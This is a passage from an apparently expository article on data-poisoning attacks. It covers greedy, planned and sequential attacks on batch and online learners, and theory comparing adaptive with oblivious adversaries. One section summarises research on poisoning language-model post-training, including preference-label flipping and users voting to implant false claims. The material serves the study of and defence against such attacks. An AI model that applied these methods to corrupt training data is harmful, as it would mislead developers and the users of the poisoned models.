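The researchers went through the ten samples for the convolutional network twice, readjusting each one while holding the other nine fixed, so the choices weren't strictly sequential. On the second pass, the first and tenth samples depend on each other, so the first is no longer a function only of the training set that existed before it. Repeated passes can correct some early choices but may still end at a local maximum.

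### Where the greedy attack stalls

Some early choices look worthless by themselves. Suppose a learner outputs the median of its training data, averaging the two middle numbers when the count is even. The clean data are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, and an attacker who wants to raise the median may inject numbers from 0 to 10.

| Tens injected | Training set | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 |
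| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |

An attacker who chooses four samples jointly finds the four tens. A greedy attacker tries every possible first number, and the median stays at 0 for all of them. If she stops when no number helps, she injects nothing. If she breaks ties at random, she may inject two zeros, and then she needs six tens instead of four. A gradient doesn't help either, because slightly changing one injected number doesn't change the median. The support vector machine has similar flat regions wherever the attack sample gets weight 0.

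The cause is how the greedy attacker measures progress, which she can change while still choosing samples one at a time. The median is the number $\theta$ with the smallest total distance to the data, so a learner that outputs it is minimising the loss $|\theta - x|$. Suppose the attacker's target is 10 and the current median is 0. She looks for the sample $x$ that most favours 10 over 0 by maximising $|0 - x| - |10 - x|$, which $x = 10$ does. She therefore injects a 10 even though the median doesn't move yet, and the same rule gives her the other three.

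### Aiming at a target model

This is the selection rule in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, where Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that it eventually brings the trained model close to the target. They measure closeness by the largest amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible sample. If $\theta_p$ is the target and $\theta_c$ the model trained on clean data, then within $T$ attack samples this gap falls to at most

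$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_p; D_0) - L(\theta_c; D_0)}{T\gamma},$$

where $L$ is now the total loss on the clean training set and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the target and the task.

The term $\alpha(T)$ comes from the theory of online learning. Although the victim trains only once, the proof treats the attacker's private calculation as a game with $T$ rounds, one for each sample she adds. Regret is the amount by which the retrained model's total loss over these rounds exceeds that of a fixed model. If the gap were at least $\varepsilon$ in every round, the retrained model's total loss on the attack samples would exceed the target's by at least $T\varepsilon$. But regret grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the gap can't stay large. The other terms in the numerator are the target's extra loss on clean data, which the attack samples must first offset. A target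 that fits the clean data fairly well is therefore easier to reach.

The guarantee requires a convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly, and enough regularisation to make the training objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. It also requires that some training set can produce the target, and that the attacker finds the best sample in each round, which Suya and colleagues do only approximately for logistic regression. The theorem is about reaching a given target and doesn't show that the target is the most damaging one.

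They also prove a lower bound on the number of attack samples. For the median example, which has no regularisation, it comes to

$$\frac{L(10; D_0) - L(0; D_0)}{\max_x \left(|0 - x| - |10 - x|\right)} = \frac{40 - 10}{10} = 3.$$

With three tens, every number from 0 to 10 is an equally good answer, and the learner outputs the midpoint, 5. The fourth ten breaks the tie in favor of 10. For support vector machines on a census data set, the attack used 12% to 16% more samples than the lower bound, so no other method could have produced the same models with many fewer.

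### Two distinct points are enough

Each sample in such an attack depends on the ones chosen before it. Koh and colleagues prove that the attacker doesn't need to choose samples this way against two common learners, two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. If any set of attack samples makes one of these learners arrive at the parameters $\hat\theta$, then copies of just two distinct points, one from each class, produce the same $\hat\theta$ without requiring more samples in total.

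The reason is easiest to see for a linear support vector machine. An attack sample inside the margin pulls on the parameters in proportion to its feature vector, and the pulls add up. Suppose three attack samples with label 1 lie inside the margin at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 4). Their combined pull is (3, 6), and three copies of their average, (1, 2), have the same combined pull. The average is also inside the margin, because the margin's edge is a straight line. So if the three original samples balanced the clean data and the regularisation at $\hat\theta$, the three copies do too, and $\hat\theta$ is still the optimum. Logistic regression needs a weighted average, but the argument is similar.

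The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner discards samples outside some allowed region and keeps the rest. That region must stay fixed and must be convex for each class, so that an average of allowed samples is itself allowed.
- The learner minimises its regularised loss exactly, and the strength of the regularisation doesn't depend on the number of samples.
- The loss is the hinge loss or a smooth loss of the form $c(-y\,\theta^\top x)$, with $c$ convex and increasing and $c''/c'$ never increasing. The logistic loss qualifies.
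- The attacker may use fractional copies of a point. In practice she has to round, which matters little in a large attack.

Under these conditions, sequential generation is only a way to compute the attack, because repeating two points can produce any model that it can. The two points still depend on the clean training set and on each other, but the attacker doesn't have to choose each copy in response to earlier ones. The attacker could even draw copies at random in the right proportions, and the draws would be independent given the clean data. Repeating one point was a poor attack on the centre-based detector because the region the detector accepted moved during the attack. Here the allowed region is fixed and the learner computes its model only once.

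With $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ distinct attack points suffice for a support vector machine, or 90 for the ten digits. Word counts violate the convexity condition because the average of two whole numbers may not be whole. Koh and colleagues therefore round at random, and they repeat each rounded sample two or three times to keep copies close together.

If the defender fits a filter to the poisoned data, the region of samples that pass it changes with the attack, so recomputing the attack can help. Koh and colleagues alternated between optimising the whole attack set and refitting the filter to the result. With 3% attack samples in the spam data, this raised the test error by only a few percentage points. In an experiment on 1s and 7s with 30% attack samples, the attack raised the error by 7.5 percentage points with refitting and by 1.1 without. They note that an earlier specialised optimisation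 had raised it by 39.

### Why sequential attacks still do well in comparisons

If two points are enough, an attack that searches for them directly should do at least as well as a sequential one. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions it uses, does this search for a given target model. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* compares the KKT attack with the sequential attack on the census data, where the attacker wants a classifier to label a group of low-income people as high-income. The clean models classified everyone in each of the three groups correctly, and the table shows the accuracy on each group after the attack.

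| Learner | Group | Attack samples | Accuracy after two-point attack | Accuracy after sequential attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1 | 1,866 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 2,097 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 2,163 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 2,005 | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 2,428 | 60.2% | 0.6% |

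The failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that two suitable points exist but not that an algorithm will find them. Suya and colleagues attribute the failures to the search for these points, which is highly non-convex for logistic regression. They also note that the KKT attack often tries to reach the target exactly with too few samples, while the sequential attack gets closer with each sample. The first row of the table supports the view that the search is at fault, because more samples shouldn't weaken a well-optimised attack. With 80% as many samples, the two-point attack had reduced accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 2.7% for the sequential attack at that stage.

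When the goal was to raise the overall error of support vector machines on images, the two methods did about equally well. In the spam experiment of Koh and colleagues, attacks differed in test error and speed because some searched better than others. A sequential attack that repeatedly adds the sample with the highest loss reached a test error of 23.7%, the KKT attack reached 22.5%, and direct gradient ascent on two points reached 18.3%. Gradient ascent took almost five hours to pass 17%, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

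Suya and colleagues also tried adding two copies of each chosen sample before retraining. On the 1s and 7s, this roughly halved the running time and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%. The small drop suggests that the attack does not rely on responding to every added sample.

The sequential method still has one practical advantage when the attacker doesn't know how many of her samples will get into the training set. She can send them in the order she computed them, because the first n samples are themselves an attack for any n. The KKT attack needs the number in advance and must be recomputed if it changes.

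### Neural networks and whole sets of samples

The two-point theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose training objective isn't convex, so a varied set of samples might damage them more than copies of a few would. But the attacker wouldn't have to choose those samples one at a time. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu compute tens of thousands of attack samples simultaneously and report that the attacks work on neural networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) fixes a target model first, then looks for a whole set of samples whose gradients at the target cancel those of the clean data. The target doesn't change during the search, so the attacker never has to retrain, which removes the main reason for working one sample at a time. However, a zero gradient in a non-convex model doesn't guarantee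 that training will end at the target.

More recent work uses "sequential" to refer to the order of training stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies large language models that developers refine in stages, for example by training on model answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Attackers may poison the data for several stages, including the data for the reward model that scores the answers. Attacks that look negligible at each stage alone can succeed in combination. The attacks depend on each other across stages, but the result does not require the attacker to compute each sample from the previous ones.

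Continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, is a test of how much access to the current model matters. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the most common attacks in this setting use the trained model to construct their samples, and presents an attack that does not use it. A continual learner carries the effects of earlier data into later training, so the order of the samples can matter even when the attacker never sees the model.

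## Looking ahead when the learner updates with every new sample

The order of samples can change an online learner's final model. Suppose a learner holds a single number, starts at 0, and moves halfway towards each number it receives. It ends at 5 if it receives 0 and then 10, but at 2.5 if it receives 10 and then 0. A learner that keeps an exact running mean is an exception, because its steps shrink so that every sample ends up with the same weight. Since each sample changes the model that later samples act on, the attacker may gain most from a sample that looks like a poor choice when she sends it.

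### Why the largest immediate gain can be the wrong choice

Take a learner that holds one number $\theta$ and moves 1% of the way towards each sample. Every clean sample is 0, and the learner starts at 0. An attacker intercepts each sample and can replace it with a number $a_t$ of her own. She wants the learner to hold 1, and at each step she pays

$$10(\theta_{t+1} - 1)^2 + a_t^2.$$

The first term grows with the learner's distance from the attacker's goal, and the second grows with the size of the attacker's change. If the attacker changes nothing, the two terms add up to 10 at every step.

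A greedy attacker starts with a sample of 0.1, which lowers the cost of that step from 10 to 9.99. She continues with similar samples, the learner settles at 0.09, and her cost is 8.27 per step from then on. An attacker who minimises her total cost over a long attack starts with a sample of about 3. The cost of her first step is 18.3, nearly twice that of doing nothing. She then gradually reduces her samples to 0.91, where the learner also settles, and her cost falls to 0.91 per step.

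The greedy attacker counts only a hundredth of each sample's total effect. A sample that moves the learner by 0.01 still leaves it displaced by 0.0099 one step later and 0.0098 the step after that, and these displacements add up to 1 over all steps. Under several update rules, however, the attacker of the centre-based detector can ignore such delayed effects.

### The attack as a control problem

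Zhang and colleagues describe online poisoning in the language of stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a system that is also subject to chance. The state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, the learner's current model and the incoming clean sample. The attacker's action is the altered sample $a_t$ that she passes on. The learner then updates to $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$, and the next clean sample arrives at random from a distribution $P$ that she doesn't know. Her cost at each step is

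$$g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t) = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t).$$

The "nefarious" cost $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, such as its distance to a target model or its loss on an example that she wants it to treat in a certain way. The perturbation cost $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much she changed the sample, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. She minimises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same cost now.

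If the attacker knew $P$, she could in principle compute the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes.

The planning attacker uses the samples she has seen so far as an estimate of $P$. At each step she simulates the next $h$ clean samples by drawing from this estimate, then computes the best $h$ actions for that sequence. She carries out only the first action, adds the next real sample to her estimate, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. One simulated sequence per step was enough in the experiments.

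The other attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network on simulated attacks, then uses the network in the real attack without retraining it. This method doesn't require the formula for the learner's update, so it also suits an attacker who can run the learner without knowing how it works. In a related study, *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the victim is itself a reinforcement learner, and the attacker starts without knowing how the victim's environment responds to the victim's actions.

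### What planning gained

Zhang and colleagues first tested both methods on artificial data from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and 1. The learner was a form of online clustering that keeps two centres and moves both towards each sample, the nearer one more strongly. The centres started at −2 and 2. The attacker wanted to move them out to −3 and 3, but the data pulled them inwards. The table shows her discounted cost at step 500.

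| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction in cost, and the other two achieved more than 99%. As in the one-number example, the successful attackers made large changes early and needed only small ones later to hold the centres in place.

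The greedy attacker sees the current model before every choice, so access to the model is clearly not enough for a strong attack. The experiment does little to show whether that access is necessary, because the attacker handles every sample and can compute the current model from the starting model and her own actions. The only new information at each step is the incoming sample, which determines her penalty for a given change.

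The ten tasks with real data gave similar results. Five used online logistic regression and five used online clustering, on data that included banknotes, breast cancer, sonar signals and handwritten digits. Each attack lasted 300 steps, with a randomly chosen starting model and target. The clairvoyant attacker had the lowest cost on all ten tasks, and the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack. In several of the logistic-regression tasks, the planning attacker's total cost rose well above the greedy attacker's during the first 50 steps but ended up lower.

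Planning far enough ahead took a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues allowed 24 hours for the 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per sample. On seven tasks, the planning attacker could look 80 steps ahead in that time, and she matched the clairvoyant attacker on all of them. On the other three, all logistic regression with 25 or more features, she could plan only 20 steps ahead. Her behaviour there was somewhere between greedy and optimal, and the learned policy did better. The shorter planning horizon may explain the difference. For the one-number learner, which uses the same step size of 0.01 as these experiments, an attacker planning 20 steps ahead counts 18% of a sample's total effect, compared with 55% for 80 steps.

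The greedy attacker's poor results for logistic regression may be due to the cost formula. As printed, the formula for those tasks uses the model before the update, so changing the current sample can only raise the current cost, and a greedy attacker would change nothing. But the clustering tasks use the model after the update, and the greedy attacker failed there too.

### What it costs not to know the data

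Zhang and colleagues also bound how much the attacker loses by planning with an estimate $\hat P$ instead of $P$. Let $\varepsilon = \int |\hat P(z) - P(z)|\,dz$ be the total difference between the two distributions, and scale the costs so that each step costs between 0 and $C_{\max}$. If she plans perfectly using $\hat P$, her expected total cost exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

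One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the size of the future cost that the attacker may misjudge at any one step, and the other comes from repeating this error at later steps. When the clean samples come from a finite data set, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of clean samples she uses for her estimate.

The bound is very loose at the values used in the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\varepsilon$, but the total cost of any attack is at most $100\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. For a data set of 1,000 distinct samples, the theorem would require about 14 million observations to guarantee such a small $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, while the attackers in the real-data experiments started with 1,000. The theorem shows that not knowing $P$ matters less as the attacker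 collects data, but the evidence that a small number of observations is enough comes from the experiments.

### From altering samples to adding them

An append-only attacker can't replace the samples other people send. Her state is the learner's current model and any stored data that affect its updates, and her action is to add a sample or wait. A penalty per added sample, or a limit on their number, can replace the perturbation penalty, which no longer makes sense without an original sample to compare with.

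Clean samples now update the model between the attacker's turns, so she can no longer compute its state from her own actions and has to observe the learner or the traffic. Both methods still work in principle, because she can include random clean updates in her simulations. The bound also still applies, but if $k$ clean samples arrive between two of her turns, her error about the next state is at most $k\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

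The size of the gains doesn't carry over, because clean samples keep pulling the learner back. To hold the one-number learner near 0.9, an attacker who supplies half of the samples must send values of about 1.8, and one who supplies 5% must send values of about 18. A learner that rejects unusual samples would probably reject values near 18.

### A greedy attack with a better yardstick

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found that a greedy attack can do about as well as a clairvoyant one. Their attacker moves each arriving label part of the way from its correct value to the value she wants the learner to predict. Her greedy rule adds a penalty for the current change to the weighted damage after the next update. She chooses the weight beforehand by simulating the attack on past data.

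The weight can make up for all the later effects that a greedy attacker ignores. In the one-number example, multiplying the damage term by 100 makes the greedy attacker's first sample 9.1, three times the best first sample. The learner then settles at 0.91, the same value it reaches under the best plan. Margiotta and colleagues assume that long-run costs dominate the attacker's total cost, so high costs at the start matter little. Their result is therefore compatible with the failure of the unweighted greedy attack.

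For linear learners they could calculate where the attack ends. Let $C$ be the cost of changing labels, relative to the damage. If the learner updates on very large batches, the best attack moves it a fraction $1/(1+C)$ of the way to the target. If the target is a classifier that gets every label wrong, the learner's accuracy collapses suddenly once $C$ falls below 1, because the learner is then closer to the target than to the truth. For a greedy attack on batches of $P$ samples, the average fraction is

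$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{P}{P+2}\,C}.$$

With $C = 1$, this is 75% when the learner updates after every sample and 55% with batches of ten, and it approaches 50% as batches grow. The attacker sees each input before she chooses how far to move its label, so she can make larger changes where they help her more. In this calculation she must treat all labels in a batch alike, and in a large batch the differences between inputs average out.

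### Choosing the place in the stream

The clairvoyant attacker of Wang and Chaudhuri may change only $K$ examples in the stream, so she has to choose which ones. In their semi-online setting, she wants to damage only the final model $w_T$. In the fully online setting, she maximises the sum of the damage to all the models the learner uses along the way.

The chain rule gives the effect of changing example $i$ on the damage $F(w_T)$ as a product:

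$$\nabla_{x_i} F = B_i^\top J_{i+1}^\top J_{i+2}^\top \cdots J_{T-1}^\top\, \nabla F(w_T).$$

Here $B_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $w_{i+1}$ with respect to the example's features $x_i$, and $J_s$ describes how a small change in the model $w_s$ alters $w_{s+1}$. The products for neighbouring examples share most of their factors, so the attacker can compute all the gradients in time proportional to $Td^2$, for $d$ features, by working backwards from the end. Maximising the loss can leave the attacker stuck at a model that gives every input the same label. Wang and Chaudhuri avoid this by having the attacker fit the model to validation data with reversed labels.

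They compared three ways of choosing positions. The Incremental Attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient. The Interval Attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive examples and keeps the best block. The Teach-and-Reinforce Attack makes a share $\alpha$ of its changes at the start of the stream and spaces the rest evenly. They also tested two simpler attacks for comparison. One computed its samples with the earlier method for support vector machines and put them in random positions, and the other only flipped labels.

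The streams had 400 examples, and the learner started from a model trained on separate data. Wang and Chaudhuri varied how quickly the learner's step size shrank and averaged the results over eight runs. The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally the strongest against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the strongest against all the models produced during the stream. The attacks designed for online learning were very effective on spam and two image tasks, where they beat both simpler attacks. They were less effective on an artificial data set with two features.

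| Step size | Models the attacker wants to damage | Where the Incremental and Interval attacks made most changes | Most frequent best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as $1/t$ | Final | Start | 0.75 |
| Shrinks as $1/t$ | All | Start | 0.75 |
| Shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Final | End | 0 |
| Shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | All | Start; Incremental more spread out on images | 0 on images, 0.75 on the others |
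| Constant | Final | End | 0 |
| Constant | All | Start; Incremental more spread out on images | 0.25 on images, 0.75 on the others |

When the step size shrinks as $1/t$, the 400th step is 400 times smaller than the first, so a late change hardly moves the model. All three attacks worked best against learners with this kind of step size. With a constant step size, later updates gradually reduce the effect of earlier ones, so an attacker who cares only about the final model should wait. If the attacker cares about the model at every step, early damage matters more because it lasts through more of the stream.

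The comparison shows that an attacker benefits from knowing the learner and the order of its data. The two benefits are hard to separate because the attacker who ignored order also used a method designed for a different learner.

### Early samples that prepare a later one

An operator who monitors accuracy and stops training when it drops may halt a steady attack before it does much damage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) propose a two-stage attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. In the first stage, altered batches make the model fragile while its accuracy stays nearly normal. In the second, one more "trigger" batch causes the drop in accuracy in a single update, before anyone can intervene.

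A learner with step size $\beta$ that trains on a batch $S$ changes its loss on validation data $V$ by approximately

$$-\beta\, \nabla L(V; \theta)^\top \nabla L(S; \theta).$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and the loss falls. The attacker uses the first stage to steer $\theta$ to a value where the product is negative, so that even an unaltered batch makes the model worse. She picks each batch to push the model partly in the direction of ordinary training, which preserves accuracy, and partly in the direction that lowers the product. She can't know the final $\theta$ in advance, so she uses the current model instead. Each choice is therefore greedy, although its purpose is to make a later update harmful. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies this use of the model's current state as the main difference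 from ordinary attacks on accuracy.

Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean data for 40 passes through the training set before attacking it. Without preparation, a trigger batch with barely visible alterations lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 80.9%. After the preparatory stage, a trigger batch that the attacker kept re-optimising lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1%. Larger alterations increased the drop to 11 points. An unaltered trigger batch would normally have helped the model slightly, but after preparation it lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Some of the largest drops relied on raising the momentum of the learner's training algorithm during the preparatory stage, and an attacker who controls only data could not do this.

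The most striking result, a fall from 82.1% to 27.7% in one update, comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send back gradients instead of data. The attacker manipulated the gradients directly, which allows much more freedom than altering images, so the result is weak evidence of what injected samples could achieve. In the tests with images, the attacker usually altered every image in each batch of the first stage. When the attacker could alter only 10% of them, the drop was about 6 points with a re-optimised trigger and 2 with a fixed one.

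### Language models trained on feedback and new data

The learners in these experiments are small by current standards. The question also matters for language models, because developers retrain them on user feedback and new data. Much of the recent work concerns preference data, records of which of two answers a person prefers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes offline training, which uses a fixed set of preferences, from online training, which collects new preferences as the model learns. An attacker can respond to intermediate models only in the online case.

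Most of the attacks researchers have tested use prepared lists. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker chooses which labels to flip in a fixed data set. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical study, the attacker uses the clean data and the learning method to work out which preferences would teach the model the chosen behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which poisoned pairs prepared beforehand made up 10% of the preference pairs. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other.

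Attacks on instruction data (example requests and answers) also use samples prepared in advance. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three such attacks at fixed poisoning rates of 1%, 4.5% and 10%, using poisoned examples written by a separate language model. Attackers don't necessarily adapt their choices when training has several stages, either. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), the attacker selects 100 samples in advance for the first stage, and the second stage uses ordinary data.

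*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies continual fine-tuning outside language models. The attack targets a world model, which predicts the effects of a robot's actions and which its developer periodically updates on recorded experience. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the pretrained weights and uses them to alter part of the recorded data before training, but she gets no feedback during the update.

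The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) depends more directly on the current model. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. She prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the answers that contain it. In a simulation with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented creature in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. Open-ended answers were much harder to change. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, only 16% of these answers repeated such claims.

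These attack samples depend on the model, which writes the answers, but no sample depends on an earlier one, because the prompts are prepared in advance and all the answers come from the model as it was before retraining. Hillel and colleagues test a single round of training. They note that a vote has little effect if the model already gives the desired answer almost every time, and that the attacker can't vote for an answer the model never gives. The most useful prompts would therefore change as the model learned. An attacker who adjusted them after each retraining would be attacking sequentially, but the experiments don't measure how much she would gain.

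## Whether adaptive attackers are stronger, and which guarantees still hold

In the attacks described so far, an attacker who responds to the current training set gains nothing against some batch learners, but against a detector whose centre moves, responding can determine whether the attack succeeds at all. Theoretical statistics has a more general way to measure this gain, which is to compare adversaries who can make the same kinds of change to the data but know different amounts about the data when they do so.

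### Three adversaries and a learner built to fail

In a fixed-distribution attack, an oblivious adversary chooses how to corrupt the data distribution before anyone draws a sample from it. A sample-adaptive adversary sees the whole clean sample before deciding what to add.

The sequential attacker falls between the two if clean samples arrive during the attack, because she knows all the earlier samples and none of the later ones. Leslie Valiant described such an attacker in 1985, calling the model "malicious noise". In it, she controls each arriving sample with probability $\nu$. If all the clean data arrive before she starts, she can see all of them and knows as much as a sample-adaptive adversary.

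A constructed example shows how much these attackers can differ in strength. Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 strings of $b$ random bits and fails exactly when the bitwise XOR of all the strings is zero. The XOR has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the strings have a 1, so the XOR of 101, 011 and 111 is 001. On clean data the learner fails with probability $2^{-b}$, about one in a million for $b = 20$.

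The oblivious adversary can't influence the XOR of all 1,000 strings unless she supplies every one of them, because a single clean string, uniformly random and independent of the others, makes the total uniformly random. The sample-adaptive adversary can make the total zero with one string by computing the XOR of all the others and adding the result. The sequential attacker can do the same at any moment, but the next clean string makes the total random again, so she succeeds only if she moves last. The table assumes 20-bit strings and an attacker who supplies 5% of them.

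| Attacker | Chance that the learner fails |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | About 1 in a million |
| Prepared list, samples related to one another | About 1 in a million |
| Sequential, at random positions | About 5% |
| Sequential, always last | 100% |
| Sample-adaptive | 100% |

The prepared list does no better than independent samples, so making the attack samples depend on each other doesn't help here. The attacker gains by making them depend on the clean samples. A footnote in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, an algorithm that accepts a set of coin flips if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. In a large sample, an oblivious adversary can barely change how often the algorithm accepts, but an adaptive one can decide the outcome.

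### Training on a random subsample

Both examples are fragile because the outcome depends on every sample. Blanc and colleagues proved that, when attackers add samples, a designer can always repair such a learner so that it does as well against the adaptive adversary as the original did against the oblivious one. If the original learner needs $n$ samples, the designer collects a larger number $m$, picks $n$ of them at random, and trains on those.

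To see how this defeats the XOR attack, suppose the designer collects 1,000 strings of 1,000 bits each, 950 clean and 50 from the attacker, and trains on a random 100 of them. Because each string has more bits than there are clean strings, there is almost certainly no group of clean strings with an XOR of zero (the probability of an exception is below $2^{-50}$). Then no two different groups of clean strings have the same XOR, because if they did, the strings found in only one of the two groups would have an XOR of zero.

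Now suppose the subsample contains five of the attacker's strings and 95 clean ones. The learner fails only if the 95 clean strings have the same XOR as her five. At most one of the more than $10^{130}$ possible groups of 95 clean strings does, and all the groups are equally likely. The same reasoning applies to other splits, so it doesn't matter how she chose her strings or how much she knew. She can still make the XOR of all 1,000 strings zero, but the learner no longer computes that XOR.

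The general proof uses a similar counting argument. For any set of added samples fixed in advance, the chance that it does noticeably better than the best oblivious attack shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. An adaptive attacker picks her set after seeing the clean data, so the proof has to rule out all possible sets at once, and the number of sets also grows exponentially with $m$. But a learner that sees only $n$ samples can hardly distinguish the attacker's full set from many copies of a few of its members. The number of noticeably different attacks therefore stops growing as $m$ increases, and the proof can rule them all out when $m$ is large enough.

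This argument fails for an adversary who removes or alters clean samples, because her options then depend on the sample she sees. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips and she may change half of them. She looks at the sample and turns it into all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Two random draws from the result always agree, yet heads and tails are equally likely overall. Independent draws from a single distribution cannot have both properties. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026; first appeared in 2024) nevertheless gives a proof that covers every type of corruption.

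An oblivious adversary can imitate the adaptive attack by first tossing a coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". Blanc and Valiant prove that, if the learner subsamples, a suitable random choice among oblivious attacks always comes close to the adaptive attack. If the attacker wants to maximise the chance of one particular outcome, at least one of those oblivious attacks does as well as the random choice among them, so seeing the sample gains her almost nothing.

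Their theorem requires a sample of size

$$m = O\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln q)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

where $q$ is the largest number of values that a single sample can have after the adversary has dealt with it. If she may only remove samples, $q$ is 2. Take any yes-or-no question about the trained model, such as whether it lets a certain message through. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can achieve against the subsampling learner is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest that the oblivious one can achieve against the original. Since malicious noise is at least as strong as the oblivious attack and essentially no stronger than the adaptive one, the result applies to Valiant's sequential attacker as well.

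### What the equivalence takes for granted

The conclusion depends on several premises, and a real system may not meet all of them:

- The clean samples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The attacker controls the same share of the larger sample as of the smaller one. If she could flood the larger sample, collecting more data would not help.
- She doesn't learn which samples the learner will use until she has sent all of hers. If the learner kept or dropped each string on arrival and she could watch, she would send the XOR of the strings kept so far, and at the end of the stream she would repeat it until the learner kept one.
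- The number of possible sample values is finite, or the learner reads only a limited number of digits.
- The designer can afford $m$ samples. With $n = 100$, 32-bit samples that the adversary may change freely, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{14}$, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified.

Because of that last number, the theorem is not a practical way to choose a sample size, though a much smaller sample may be enough for a particular learner, as it was for the XOR. The theorem also requires $m$ to grow with the length of the XOR strings, so it doesn't cover strings longer than the whole sample. And it compares two attackers without protecting against either. For example, if obvious spam filled with dictionary words ruins a filter, it will also ruin one that trains on a random tenth of its mail.

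Many learners don't need the repair. Blanc and colleagues prove this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of spam that contains a certain word. When the sample is large enough, an attacker who sees it can't push those averages noticeably further than an oblivious one. To their knowledge, every existing algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise can be written in this form. They also mention that one natural method, selecting relevant features with Lasso, does need the repair. Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and it often selects the wrong features when the attacker has seen the data but succeeds when she has not.

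### Testing a mean in many dimensions

Equivalence "up to polynomial factors" leaves room for real differences. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found one in a standard statistical task. A tester receives samples from a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, and must decide whether its mean is zero or at least a distance $\alpha$ from zero. On clean data it can simply compare the length of the samples' average with a threshold, which takes about $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ samples. If an adaptive adversary corrupts a share $\nu$ of the samples, the best possible tester needs about

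$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\; \frac{d\nu^2}{\alpha^4}\right),$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Against an oblivious one it needs about

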